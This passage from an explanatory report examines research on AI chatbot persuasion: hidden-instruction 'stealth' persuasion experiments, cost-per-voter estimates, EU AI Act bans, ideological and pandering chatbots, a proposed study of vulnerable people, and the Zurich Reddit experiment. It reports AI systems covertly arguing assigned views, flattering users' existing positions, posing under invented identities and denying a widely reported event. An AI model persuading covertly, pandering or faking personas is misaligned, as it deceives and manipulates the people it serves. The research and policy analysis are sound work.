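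Talking with a version of Google's Gemini lowered people's belief in their own theories by about 7 points on a 100-point scale in both experiments, compared with a chat about cats and dogs. It also worked better than reading a list of 15 facts. Little was known about the man who shot at Trump, so the model relied less on evidence than models had when discussing older theories, and more often encouraged people to wait for reliable information and asked what would change their minds.

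The people who believed their theories most strongly were no harder to persuade. In the Trump experiment, the strength of people's initial belief made no detectable difference, and in the Kirk experiment, the conversation worked slightly better on stronger believers. These results help fill a gap left by the experiments on uncertain people, but a belief formed last week may be much easier to give up than one central to someone's life. The conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on support for political violence, though support was already so low that it had little room to fall.

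Using a chatbot to correct conspiracy theories soon after an event also has risks. In 34 conversations, the model wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered, presumably because its training data predated the murder. A chatbot that denies a widely reported event gives conspiracy theorists another reason to suspect a cover-up.

It is also unclear whether correcting one rumour protects people from the next. Two months after the first experiment, people who had received the correction were less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt on Trump's life would stay hidden. But the correction in the Kirk experiment had no significant effect on beliefs about a mass shooting at a church. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) similarly found that conversations with AI lowered belief in misinformation without building lasting skill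 at recognizing it. People may therefore need a separate correction for each falsehood.

Corrections may also fail to reach the people who need them most. Researchers paid these participants to talk to a model that disagreed with them, and those people may never start such a conversation on their own.

### What European law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act bans some of this persuasion. The text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation. This ban applies only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A second ban, on subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques, protects everyone but also requires a distortion of behaviour and significant harm.

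If a chatbot persuades a lonely pensioner that the water meter is dangerous, and the pensioner refuses it and pays a small monthly surcharge, that might not count as significant harm. It probably would if the chatbot persuaded the pensioner to spend their savings on a device that blocks radio waves. If the pensioner merely lies awake worrying, a lawyer would first have to show that the chatbot had distorted their behaviour at all. Most persuasion experiments measure beliefs, so even a large effect would fall well short of proving a violation.

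The requirement of significant harm keeps the ban from covering ordinary advertising, but it may also exclude a campaign that slightly misleads a million people without significantly harming any of them. Akbulut and colleagues set a lower threshold in their research partly because small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society.

The law's categories also match the evidence on harm better than the evidence on susceptibility. Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory text, lists people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities as examples of vulnerable groups. Someone in extreme poverty has more to lose from a bad decision, whether or not a chatbot can persuade them more easily. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, age did not reliably predict susceptibility, while trust in AI, which the article doesn't mention, was one of the strongest predictors. Galli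 and Novelli argue that everyone who interacts with AI is vulnerable to some degree, depending on how the system works, and that courts could read "specific social situation" broadly enough to include this kind of vulnerability. That reading would protect more people but make it harder for companies to know what the ban covers.

The bans have applied since February 2025, but authorities could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), its AI Office handles systems made by the same company as the underlying model and systems built into very large platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most of the rest, and in May 2026 some countries had not yet designated theirs. Fines can reach €35 million, according to the compliance guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices*.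 This could deter a company with a popular chatbot, but probably not a fraudster in Cambodia or a foreign intelligence service running an open-weight model.

Some responses to the Commission's consultation called for further bans, including one on AI-generated personas in political messaging. The Commission concluded that this practice did not seem harmful enough to ban. It said that the worst companion and therapy chatbots could fall under the existing bans if they manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities.

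Since August 2026, the Act has also required chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with AI. A chatbot that let a resident believe it was a retired plumber would break this rule. But participants in Costello and colleagues' experiments knew they were talking to AI, and models still raised their belief in conspiracy theories. The warning that Orchinik and Rand tested also told people that the AI might have instructions to persuade them.

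## How large are the effects outside experiments?

In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to discuss a chosen subject with a model, which gets several minutes to argue. Outside an experiment, a persuader has to wait for the subject to come up, or raise it and risk looking odd. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much a chatbot could change people's opinions under those conditions.

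### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

The researchers emailed nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, inviting them to use a new AI assistant. About 4,400 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. The assistant worked much like ChatGPT and let people choose between two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. For the first four weeks, people earned small payments for tasks such as planning a trip, and their trust in the assistant rose slightly.

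The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them had an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. If they had no view, it argued for a randomly chosen side. It was instructed to bring up the subject only briefly, and only when a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups kept the ordinary assistant, but the 632 people in one of them also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

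Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected it to be an easy subject. Few Americans have firm views on it, and it can come up naturally when people ask about jobs, money or automation. AI companies also have a plausible interest in it, as a possible response to the unemployment their products might cause.

The hidden instructions moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations toward the side the assistant argued for, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. This shift was barely statistically significant in a one-sided test. The single open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 1 percentage point with the hidden instructions, which was not significant, and by 21 points with the open conversation.

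Part of this tenfold gap comes from timing. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards and cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later. An earlier test on the same platform suggests how much the effect might have faded. During the first four weeks, they gave some people's assistants hidden instructions to present social media as good for mental health, then paid people to discuss social media. Compared with a balanced assistant, this moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, but the effect fell to 0.10 three weeks later and 0.03 after nine weeks. If the effect of the open conversation had faded at the same rate, it would have dropped from 0.36 to about 0.06 after nine weeks.

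The social media test also shows that hidden instructions can change opinions when people are already discussing the subject. Secrecy alone therefore doesn't explain why the assistant had so little effect on opinions about basic income, in either direction.

### Who heard the argument

Over the eight weeks, 60% of the people with the biased assistant had at least one conversation in which it mentioned basic income. After five weeks, only a third had, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested questions about money on the home page. They estimated that reaching 60% without these changes would have taken another 11 weeks. Even with the changes, the assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations.

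Most political subjects would have given a persuader fewer chances than everyday questions about money and work, which made up 4.5% of conversations on the platform. Immigration made up 0.3% and abortion 0.04%, and the November 2026 midterm elections came up in about 0.7%. A subject as narrow as water meters could come up very rarely.

The 0.034 is an intent-to-treat effect, so it averages over everyone who had the biased assistant, including people who never heard its argument. To estimate the effect on those who did, Velez and colleagues divided it by the increase in the share of people who heard the assigned side at least once, which was 51 percentage points among those who answered the final survey. They used this figure instead of the 60% because the assistant sometimes mentioned basic income without arguing its assigned side. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives about 0.067, and the unrounded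 figures give 0.068. The calculation assumes that the hidden instructions had no effect on people who never heard the argument.

If the only problem had been that few people heard the argument, this figure would have been close to 0.36. It was less than a fifth of that, probably because the argument was so short. When the assistant raised basic income while helping with a task such as a budget, it typically used 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. That left little room to make the case for basic income or to include the checkable claims that seem to make models persuasive.

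Hearing the argument more often did not seem to persuade people more. The researchers replayed people's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings each person would give the biased assistant. The third of people with the most predicted openings later heard an average of 1.87 arguments, and the third with the fewest heard 0.78, but the two groups' opinions moved by about the same amount. However, if every argument had an equal effect, the first group would have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations further than the second, which is too little for an experiment of this size to detect. The result is also weak evidence about what fifty arguments would do.

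Recent arguments may have mattered more than frequent ones. The effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had given the assistant a chance to make an argument within 24 hours of the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had done so within a week. The researchers did not plan this comparison or choose these people at random, but the pattern fits an effect that fades within days. If so, an eight-week average could understate the effect a chatbot might have just before an election.

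### What the users noticed

People with the biased assistant were slightly more likely than others to say that it felt biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) or was trying to persuade them (by 0.13). They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it about as much as others did and sent it about as many messages, so there is no sign that they had started to leave. People who had the open conversation were far more suspicious. They were 1.55 standard deviations more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them than people who had chatted about something unrelated.

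Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would struggle to persuade its users both strongly and secretly. A chatbot that argued more often or more forcefully would be easier to catch, and outsiders could look for changes in how it answers the same questions. Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit in which 160 Americans asked the same election questions in their own ChatGPT accounts just before the midterms, twice with the chatbot's memory on and twice with it off. Such an audit could reveal a bias that depends on what a chatbot remembers about someone, which a test on a new account would miss.

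The experiment may overstate what a company could do in some ways and understate it in others. The subject was easy, and the payments and added features created more openings than ordinary use would. But the researchers kept the instructions restrained and did not train the models to be more persuasive, which a company could do. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which may have worked as a weak version of Orchinik and Rand's warning.

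### Multiplying the terms

A rough formula shows why a model can be very persuasive in an experiment and still achieve little outside one:

**impact = people reached × share who engage × change per person × share of the change that lasts**

Suppose a persuader wants people across a large region to oppose the new water meters. All the numbers below are invented. A change of 10 percentage points means a net gain of 10 opponents for every 100 people who engage.

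| Campaign | People reached | Share who engage | Change (percentage points) | Share that lasts | Lasting new opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An advert invites people to talk to a chatbot | 1,000,000 | 1% | 10 | 20% | 200 |
| The same advert, with a model twice as persuasive | 1,000,000 | 1% | 20 | 20% | 400 |
| The same advert, with ten times the response | 1,000,000 | 10% | 10 | 20% | 2,000 |
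| A popular chatbot mentions the meters in passing | 1,000,000 | 50% | 1 | 20% | 1,000 |

Doubling any term doubles the result, so the term that varies most in practice matters most. The change per person varies fairly little among good persuaders. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models moved opinion by about 13 points and coached debaters by about 10, so replacing the debater with a model would increase the impact by about a third. The share of people who engage can vary several hundredfold. Fewer than one in a thousand voters accepted the emailed invitation from Velez and colleagues, while 60% of the people who then used the biased assistant encountered its subject.

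In the invented example, the chatbot persuades very few of the people who use it, but it wins over five times as many opponents as the advert because it already has an audience. A small effect per person is therefore not very reassuring if the persuader controls a chatbot that millions of people use.

The terms in the formula also affect one another. People who answer an advert about water meters may already be worried about them, which could make them easier or harder to persuade than the average resident. The 0.034 already includes people who never heard the argument, so multiplying it by 60% would account for them twice.

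### The price of attention

Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that getting somebody's attention is much harder than being persuasive. The best evidence for this comes from Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), who tried to buy people's attention and estimated the cost of persuading one voter with a chatbot in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*.

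Two survey experiments with 10,417 people compared chatbots with videos, some of which were real campaign adverts. The chatbots, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were about as persuasive as the videos. In the first experiment, both raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state residents pay. Support rose by about 13 percentage points immediately and was still about 5 points higher five weeks later.

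The researchers then bought adverts on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations. Including 5 cents to run the model, each conversation cost $3.68. If each one raised support by 5 percentage points, it would take 20 conversations to gain one lasting supporter, at a cost of about $74. Offering people $1 to take part reduced this to $53, and recruiting them through the survey company Prolific reduced it to $48. The estimate for conventional video adverts was $100. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the final version of the paper gives a nearly identical range for chatbots, $48 to $75.

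Conventional adverts presumably have less effect in the real world than in an experiment, where people have to watch them. To compare their cost with a chatbot's, Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of the effect would remain, and used the lowest answer, 1%. Using the median answer, 14%, cuts the cost of gaining a supporter through conventional adverts from $100 to about $7, far below the cost of using a chatbot. Yet the researchers assumed that the chatbot would work as well in the real world as in the experiment, even though their transcripts suggested that people recruited through Meta were less persuadable or less engaged than those recruited through Prolific. The estimate therefore doesn't show that chatbots are cheaper.

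In the first Meta campaign, nearly 99% of the cost of each conversation was spent on getting someone to start it. Even when the researchers offered $1, only 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the advert sent the chatbot more than one message. Language models have made arguments very cheap to produce, but that saves a persuader little if arguments were never the main expense.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people, in which newer models were more persuasive than standard campaign adverts. More persuasive models would lower the cost per supporter, but they wouldn't make anyone more likely to click on an advert.

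*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes a similar case from the 2026 midterms. One campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its text-message chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about 17 to 34 of every 10,000 voters targeted. Tadepalli adds that people who volunteer for experiments probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly, and trust the AI by default.

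Tadepalli's evidence from the election results is much weaker. Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated adverts, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But using AI to make an advert is very different from having a chatbot argue with voters. Many other things also influence elections, so if AI had won Republicans an extra percentage point, nobody could have detected it in those results.

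The attention argument applies best to persuaders who need to change many minds, and a fraudster needs to change very few. Suppose a conversation costs $3.68, as it did in the first Meta campaign, and one conversation in 500 ends with someone handing over $5,000. That success rate would be too low for a political campaign, but the fraudster would spend $1,840 for each victim and make a profit of $3,160.

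### Audiences that come looking

A group that wants to persuade its own sympathizers may not have to buy their attention. Suppose some residents already distrust the water company and visit the same online forum every evening. They want better reasons to oppose the meters, if only to win an argument with a neighbour. Williams's market for rationalizations depends on this kind of demand, which could raise the share who engage from 1% to well over half.

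Some evidence suggests that people choose chatbots that share their politics. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, built two fact-checking chatbots, one that used left-leaning news sources and was instructed to reflect a left-leaning outlook, and a right-leaning counterpart. In an experiment with 293 Americans who could pick either one, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Three-quarters of moderates chose the left-leaning one.

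In another experiment, though, a chatbot that people thought shared their politics was only slightly more persuasive, mainly on true headlines that favoured the other side. The 412 participants used both chatbots, and each changed how much they trusted news headlines, whether or not they thought it shared their politics. When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, people's trust in the headline fell by about 1 point on a five-point scale, roughly as much as it rose when the chatbot correctly called a true headline true.

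If this holds more widely, an ideological chatbot gains most of its influence by attracting users rather than by being more convincing once they arrive. However, participants were paid to use a chatbot and had only two to choose from, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would look for one themselves. Both chatbots also cited professional fact-checkers where possible and were usually right, which a chatbot built to promote a false claim would not be.

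In another experiment, University of Washington researchers had Democrats and Republicans make political decisions with help from a liberal, conservative or unmodified version of ChatGPT. Members of both parties who talked to a biased version leaned toward its views. This suggests that an ideological chatbot could influence its users, but the experiment did not test whether people would choose to use one.

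Ideological chatbots are already available. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes Gab AI and Truth Search, which conservative social media companies built as alternatives to chatbots they considered liberal. But someone who goes to a partisan chatbot for support may get arguments for the other side. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions* reports a Washington Post test in which Grok gave more right-leaning answers than other chatbots but still presented left-leaning arguments more often.

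Ordinary chatbots may reinforce people's existing views, even if they weren't built to be partisan. In *AI Pandering*, ChatGPT and Grok discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with simulated users. The chatbots moved toward endorsing the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, and recommended different news sources to liberals and conservatives. By contrast, a Financial Times analysis reported in Hvylya's *Grok Nudges Right, GPT Nudges Left* found that chatbots on average steered simulated hardliners on both sides away from extreme beliefs, even when they had information about the user's politics. Both results could be true, since a chatbot can validate someone's position and still describe a milder version of it. Neither analysis measured what real people believed afterwards.

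People sometimes look for arguments against their own views, as on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where users post an opinion and invite others to dispute it. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts there that used GPT-4o, and these reportedly ranked in the 98th percentile of users at changing minds (Linch 2026, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*). Some of the accounts claimed false identities, such as a trauma counsellor. This is a rare case of a model using invented personas to persuade people who had not agreed to an experiment. But the forum's users had asked for someone to argue with them, so the accounts did not have to win their attention.

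A willing audience raises one term in the formula but may lower others. Suppose the forum has 2,000 members, 60% of them read the new arguments, opposition to the meters rises by 5 percentage points among those readers, and 80% of that change lasts because members keep coming back. That makes 48 lasting new opponents, compared with 200 from the advert. The number is lower because the forum is small and most of its members already opposed the meters. This is a problem for a persuader who wants to win a referendum, but it may not be for one who wants a few people to damage the meters, because the formula only estimates how many people change their minds, not what they do next.

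The eight-week experiment doesn't show how well this would work, because Velez and colleagues had the assistant argue against people's views. Users might be less suspicious of an assistant that supported their existing views. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which people consistently trusted and preferred chatbots that tended to agree with them. If so, a company could have its chatbot argue more often and at greater length before users objected. However, the chatbot might mainly harden the views of users who already agreed, which a survey of their opinions could miss.

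## What studies would measure the effect on vulnerable people?

Researchers have mostly studied false claims, tailoring and author personas in separate experiments, on adults who take online surveys. To measure how a persona-tuned model could affect vulnerable people, they would have to vary the persona and the argument independently in one experiment, and include enough vulnerable people to compare with everyone else. The experiment would need about 13,600 participants, and the researchers would have to avoid harming them.

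### Six messages about an invented town

Researchers could invent a town that has to choose between two equally good new water meters, A and B. They would write a fact sheet about both meters, then try to persuade participants that the town should buy A. They would randomly assign each participant to one of six messages.

| Message | Writer | Author persona | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Model | None | The same for everyone |
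| Tailored | Model | None | Fitted to the reader |
| Persona | Model | Someone from the reader's own group | The same for everyone |
| Persona and tailored | Model | Someone from the reader's own group | Fitted to the reader |
| Human | Person | None | Fitted to the reader |
| Control | Model | None | None (an unrelated text) |

Each of the five arguments has 250 words and makes eight checkable claims, all true according to the fact sheet. Without these limits, a tailored message might do worse only because the model used half of it to sympathize with the reader, as seems to have happened in the small debate experiment by Timm and colleagues. The researchers would also need a strict rule for what counts as a claim. Costello and colleagues found about 35 claims per conversation, but only 12 or 13 were both specific enough to check and relevant to the participant's theory.

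A study should compare tailored arguments with the single argument that worked best in a pilot, because a persuader with no reader profiles would use that one. Comparing them with a mediocre argument would make tailoring look more effective than it is.

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Does a made-to-order argument change beliefs? | Plain and control |
| Does tailoring add anything? | Tailored and plain |
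| Does the persona add anything? | Persona and plain |
| Does tailoring work better with a persona? | The gain from tailoring with a persona, and the gain without one |
| Does it matter that a model wrote the text? | Tailored and human |
| Are vulnerable people more susceptible to tailoring? | The gain from tailoring among vulnerable people, and the gain among others |

Suppose the plain message raises support for meter A by 6 points, the tailored one by 7, the persona by 8, and the persona and tailoring together by 12. Tailoring then adds 1 point without the persona and 4 points with it, so using both adds 3 points more than the sum of their separate effects. An experiment that compared only the plain message with the combined one would find a gain of 6 points but couldn't show how much of it came from tailoring, the persona, or their interaction.

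The comparison with the human-written message is less informative than it looks, because models seem to out-persuade people mainly by making more claims, and this design removes that advantage. It would show whether a model chooses and words its reasons better than a person with the same profile, but not which of them is more dangerous in practice.

Costello and colleagues left out a control group because people in earlier experiments of this kind barely changed their beliefs after talking with an AI about something else. That may not hold for people with memory problems, who could give a different answer the second time regardless of what they read in between. It is easy to find an unrelated subject for a control group to discuss. Velez and colleagues used autumn.

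A fixed message is also less realistic than a conversation. But in a conversation, even a model without a profile can tailor its replies, which would blur the comparison. It makes sense to start with fixed messages, then repeat the most effective ones as conversations.

### Choosing whom to compare

"Vulnerable" is too broad a category for one experiment, because a bereaved pensioner, a 14-year-old and someone with paranoid thoughts have little in common. Researchers would do better to pick one kind of vulnerability, such as loneliness, and measure it before participants read any messages.

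Researchers can randomly assign messages but not loneliness. If lonely participants respond more to tailored messages, the reason could be that they trust AI more or have less education, both of which predicted larger changes in belief in the experiments by Costello and colleagues. Measuring such traits and comparing lonely people with otherwise similar people would help, but it can't rule out unmeasured differences.

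Recruitment would matter at least as much. Survey companies' attention checks would screen out many of the people this experiment is about, so researchers would have to recruit through clinics, charities and home visits. They would also need a profile of each reader. Velez and colleagues asked participants who already used AI to bring a document from their usual chatbot to pass their preferences on to the new assistant. Such a document would be a realistic profile but might contain very private material, so participants should be able to read it and delete parts before handing it over.

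### Different beliefs without any wish

If a tailored message greatly changed lonely readers' views, it may have set off motivated reasoning, or the readers may simply have found its reasons good. In a 2019 review of research on climate opinions, James Druckman and Mary McGrath explained why the two are hard to tell apart. People who want only the correct answer can still draw different conclusions from the same evidence, because they start with different beliefs or trust different sources.

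Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each think there is a 50% chance that their meters are dangerous, and a laboratory then reports that the meters are safe. Someone with no wish about the answer would compare how likely that report was in each case:

**chance of danger = likelihood of the report if dangerous ÷ (likelihood if dangerous + likelihood if safe)**

This short form of Bayes' rule works because all three started at 50%.

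| Resident | View of the laboratory | Likelihood of the report if the meters are dangerous | Likelihood if they are safe | New chance of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | It is independent and usually right | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Ben | It reports whatever the company pays for | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Chloe | Companies mostly buy such reports when they have something to hide | 60% | 40% | 60% |

Ana's and Chloe's views moved in opposite directions after they read the same report, though both wanted only the truth. A researcher who saw only their answers might easily conclude that Chloe was protecting a belief she liked.

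Author personas make this problem worse. A reader who trusts a retired plumber about water meters may be loyal to people like themselves, or may reasonably assume that plumbers know about meters. The political experiments that Pate and colleagues repeated on language models have a similar weakness. If you learn that your party's leaders support an energy law, you may support it out of loyalty, but you may also trust their judgment and treat their support as evidence that the law is good. Researchers could partly address this by matching the persona to the reader on something irrelevant to the claim, such as a home town, and then asking readers how knowledgeable the author seemed.

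A better remedy is to assign the wish at random. The researchers could promise some participants $5 if a panel of engineers later decides that meter A is better, and promise the rest $5 whatever the panel decides. People with a stake would hope that A is better but earn nothing by saying so. Because the stake is random, the two groups should, on average, start with the same beliefs and trust the same sources. The researchers could also give half of each group an accuracy goal by telling them that they will have to explain their rating to an engineer.

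If tailored messages work by giving people reasons for what they already want to believe, tailoring should increase persuasion more among people with a stake in the conclusion, and the accuracy goal should shrink that extra gain. If they work instead by giving readers information that matters to them, having a stake should make little difference.

A null result would be hard to interpret, because a $5 stake creates a weak wish compared with a widow's wish to believe that a new online friend is real. Accuracy goals can be weak too. In the energy experiment, asking people to justify their opinions did not change them, but the cue about party loyalty did. In the experiment on fracking and nanotubes, prompts for accuracy did help counter politicized information. The researchers should therefore ask participants how much they hope that A wins, to check that the stake created a wish. They could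 also run this part on ordinary adults first, since the way tailoring works probably doesn't depend on loneliness, and researchers shouldn't recruit vulnerable people for a question that others can answer.

### What to measure

The main outcome would be belief, rated from 0 to 100 before and after the message. Participants should also say how confident they are in that rating. Someone who answers 50 may have no idea which meter is better, or may have thought carefully and decided that the two are equal. A persuader would probably find the first person much easier to move. Researchers could also use confidence ratings to detect a belief hardening when it is already too close to 100 to rise.

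A study of resistance to correction should have all participants, including the control group, read the same correction and then rate their belief again. In the first three experiments by Costello and colleagues, only people who had heard the case for a theory received the correction, so the results don't show how much it would have lowered belief in people who hadn't heard that case. Suppose the correction lowers belief from 50 to 40 in the control group and from 60 to 47 in readers of the tailored message. Belief fell further among the readers, but it is still 7 points higher than it would have been without the message.

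To test whether a belief matters enough for people to act on it, a study could let participants spend up to $1 of their bonus on supporting meter A specifically. This would avoid the ambiguity in Akbulut and colleagues' investment task, where people staked money on whatever strategy they had ended up with. The researchers should refund the money afterwards, especially to people who have little.

The last measure, belief after several weeks, conflicts with correcting participants promptly. If researchers correct a false belief within minutes, as they should when it concerns the real world, they can't find out how long it would have lasted. Using an invented town partly solves this problem, because nobody will act on a belief about which meter the town should buy. The researchers could correct half of the participants immediately and the rest after four weeks, provided everyone agreed beforehand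 to wait for a full explanation. They would then learn how long the belief lasts without correction and whether the effect of an early correction lasts.

### How many people it would take

The number of participants depends on how small a gain the researchers want to detect and how much people vary:

**people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ gain²**

SD is the standard deviation of the change in belief. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of finding a gain that isn't there. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. The 2 appears because both groups' averages are uncertain.

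The first experiment by Costello and colleagues gives a rough figure for the standard deviation. Belief rose by 13.6 points (95% confidence interval 12.2 to 15.1) among the roughly 546 people who heard the case for a theory. Dividing half the width of that interval, 1.45 points, by 1.96 gives a standard error of 0.74, and multiplying that by the square root of 546 gives a standard deviation of about 17 points.

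To detect a 2-point gain from tailoring, the researchers would therefore need 2 × 7.85 × 289 ÷ 4, or about 1,130 people in each group. Testing whether the gain differs between lonely people and others would take four times as many people in total. There would be four groups instead of two, and each would need twice as many people because the result depends on four uncertain averages instead of two.

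| What the researchers want to detect | People per cell | Cells | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2-point gain from tailoring | 1,130 | 2 | 2,260 |
| A 0.43-point gain from tailoring | 24,500 | 2 | 49,000 |
| A 2-point difference in the gain between lonely people and others | 2,270 | 4 | 9,080 |
| A 5-point difference in the gain between lonely people and others | 360 | 4 | 1,440 |
| A 2-point difference in how much the persona boosts tailoring, between lonely people and others | 4,540 | 8 | 36,300 |

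The 0.43 points is the average gain from tailoring in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*.

The six-message experiment could use the same people for several comparisons. With about 1,135 lonely participants and 1,135 others per message, or about 13,600 people in total, the researchers could detect a 2-point gain from tailoring within either population. Combining the messages with and without a persona would also give them about 2,270 people in each of the four cells they need to compare the two populations.

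The last row of the table is closest to what people fear, that a sympathetic persona with a tailored argument works especially well on vulnerable people. Testing it would also take the most resources. For people who are hard to recruit, such as those in the early stages of dementia, a 5-point difference would be a more realistic target. An experiment with 1,440 people could miss a small extra vulnerability but would probably detect a large one.

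These totals may be too low. The same calculation for people who heard the case against a theory gives a standard deviation of about 24, which would double every number in the table. The participants also all started out uncertain, and a more varied group could react in more varied ways. Following people up would require even more participants. In the side experiment on social media by Velez and colleagues, 2,922 people answered at first and 2,504 answered three weeks later, when the effect had shrunk by 40%. If a 2-point gain faded to 1.2 points and the same share of people dropped out, researchers would have to start with almost 3,700 people per group instead of 1,130.

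### Consent, correction and when to stop

Participants in the experiments by Costello and colleagues agreed beforehand to take part in a study that might show them inaccurate information. Telling participants this probably makes the messages less persuasive, since the short warnings tested by Orchinik and Rand cut the effect of persuasion by about half. Researchers could still compare messages because everyone in the study would get the same warning, but they would find smaller differences than a persuader would produce without one.

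Some people can't give meaningful consent. A person with advanced dementia may agree to read messages after being warned that they are misleading, then forget the warning before the first one arrives. A relative's permission doesn't solve this, because the warning only protects a reader who remembers it. Researchers should start with vulnerable people who can understand the warning and repeat it back.

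The correction has to work for each person, and averages can hide those it fails. One participant in the second experiment by Costello and colleagues was 49% sure that the government uses chemtrails to control behaviour. After talking with GPT-4o, the participant was 99% sure and wrote about standing up to people in power. The correction lowered this to 10%. If the participant had closed the browser before the correction, they would have left almost certain of something false. Researchers therefore need a way to reach everyone who drops out halfway, and distressed people may be the most likely to do so.

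In the first experiment, hearing the case for one conspiracy theory also raised belief in others that the conversation had not mentioned, but the correction dealt only with the false claims the model had made. A correction for vulnerable people should cover related beliefs too. Akbulut and colleagues ended their experiments with a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to check that people had understood. For someone who lives alone, a phone call from the research team might work better.

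The researchers should also decide in advance when to stop. For example, they could check after the first 200 lonely participants and halt the experiment if average belief after the correction is more than 3 points above where it started. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, the change from the start to the end of the correction had a standard deviation of about 21 points. That makes the margin of error about 3 points with 200 people, so researchers who checked fewer could easily miss a failing correction or stop the experiment for no reason. If any participant becomes distressed or tries to buy something because of a message, a person should step in at once, regardless of the group's average.

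Stand-in claims reduce the danger further. Akbulut and colleagues, who used invented funds and food supplements, consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment. But a harmless claim may be a poor test of tailoring. Few people care which meter an imaginary town buys, so a tailored message may have no strong motive to appeal to. Describing a transmitter beside a child's bed could appeal to a stronger motive, but it could also leave a parent worried about a real meter.

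Another option is to persuade vulnerable people of something true that would help them. Researchers could write plain and tailored messages explaining that a bank will never ask for a password, and see whether tailoring helps lonely people more than others. If it does, tailoring would probably help a fraudster too. Models were about as good at raising belief in conspiracy theories as at lowering it, which is some reason to expect the result to carry over to false claims. It might not carry over fully, because an honest writer has fewer facts to choose from when arguing for a false claim.

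### The Reddit experiment

University of Zurich researchers secretly used dozens of accounts to post AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView from November 2024 to March 2025, as Willison (2025) describes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 "deltas", which users award to comments that change or seriously challenge their view. That is about one delta for every 13 comments.

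404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts' invented identities included a sexual assault survivor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers read the comments before posting them, but they could not have known whether a reader was a child, or a real survivor who might confide in the fake one.

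eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* reports that when the researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment, they apologized for breaking its rule against AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators disagreed, pointing out that OpenAI had used data from the same forum without experimenting on people who had not consented, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). It also promised to review how it assesses such research. The researchers decided not to publish, so the public got no finished study from the risk the forum's users took.

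People may behave differently when nobody is paying them to answer a survey, as the researchers argued, but a study can be realistic even when participants consent to it. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, participants knew they were in a study but not which subject the assistant would raise. Deltas are also a poor measure of belief because they don't show how far a view moved or whether it moved back, and they leave out everyone who read the discussion without replying.

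The reaction to the Zurich experiment could discourage careful researchers as well as careless ones. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias (2025) called the experiment unethical but defended open experiments on questions that matter to the public. If universities stopped running such experiments, much of the remaining evidence would come from companies studying their own users.

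### Simulated readers

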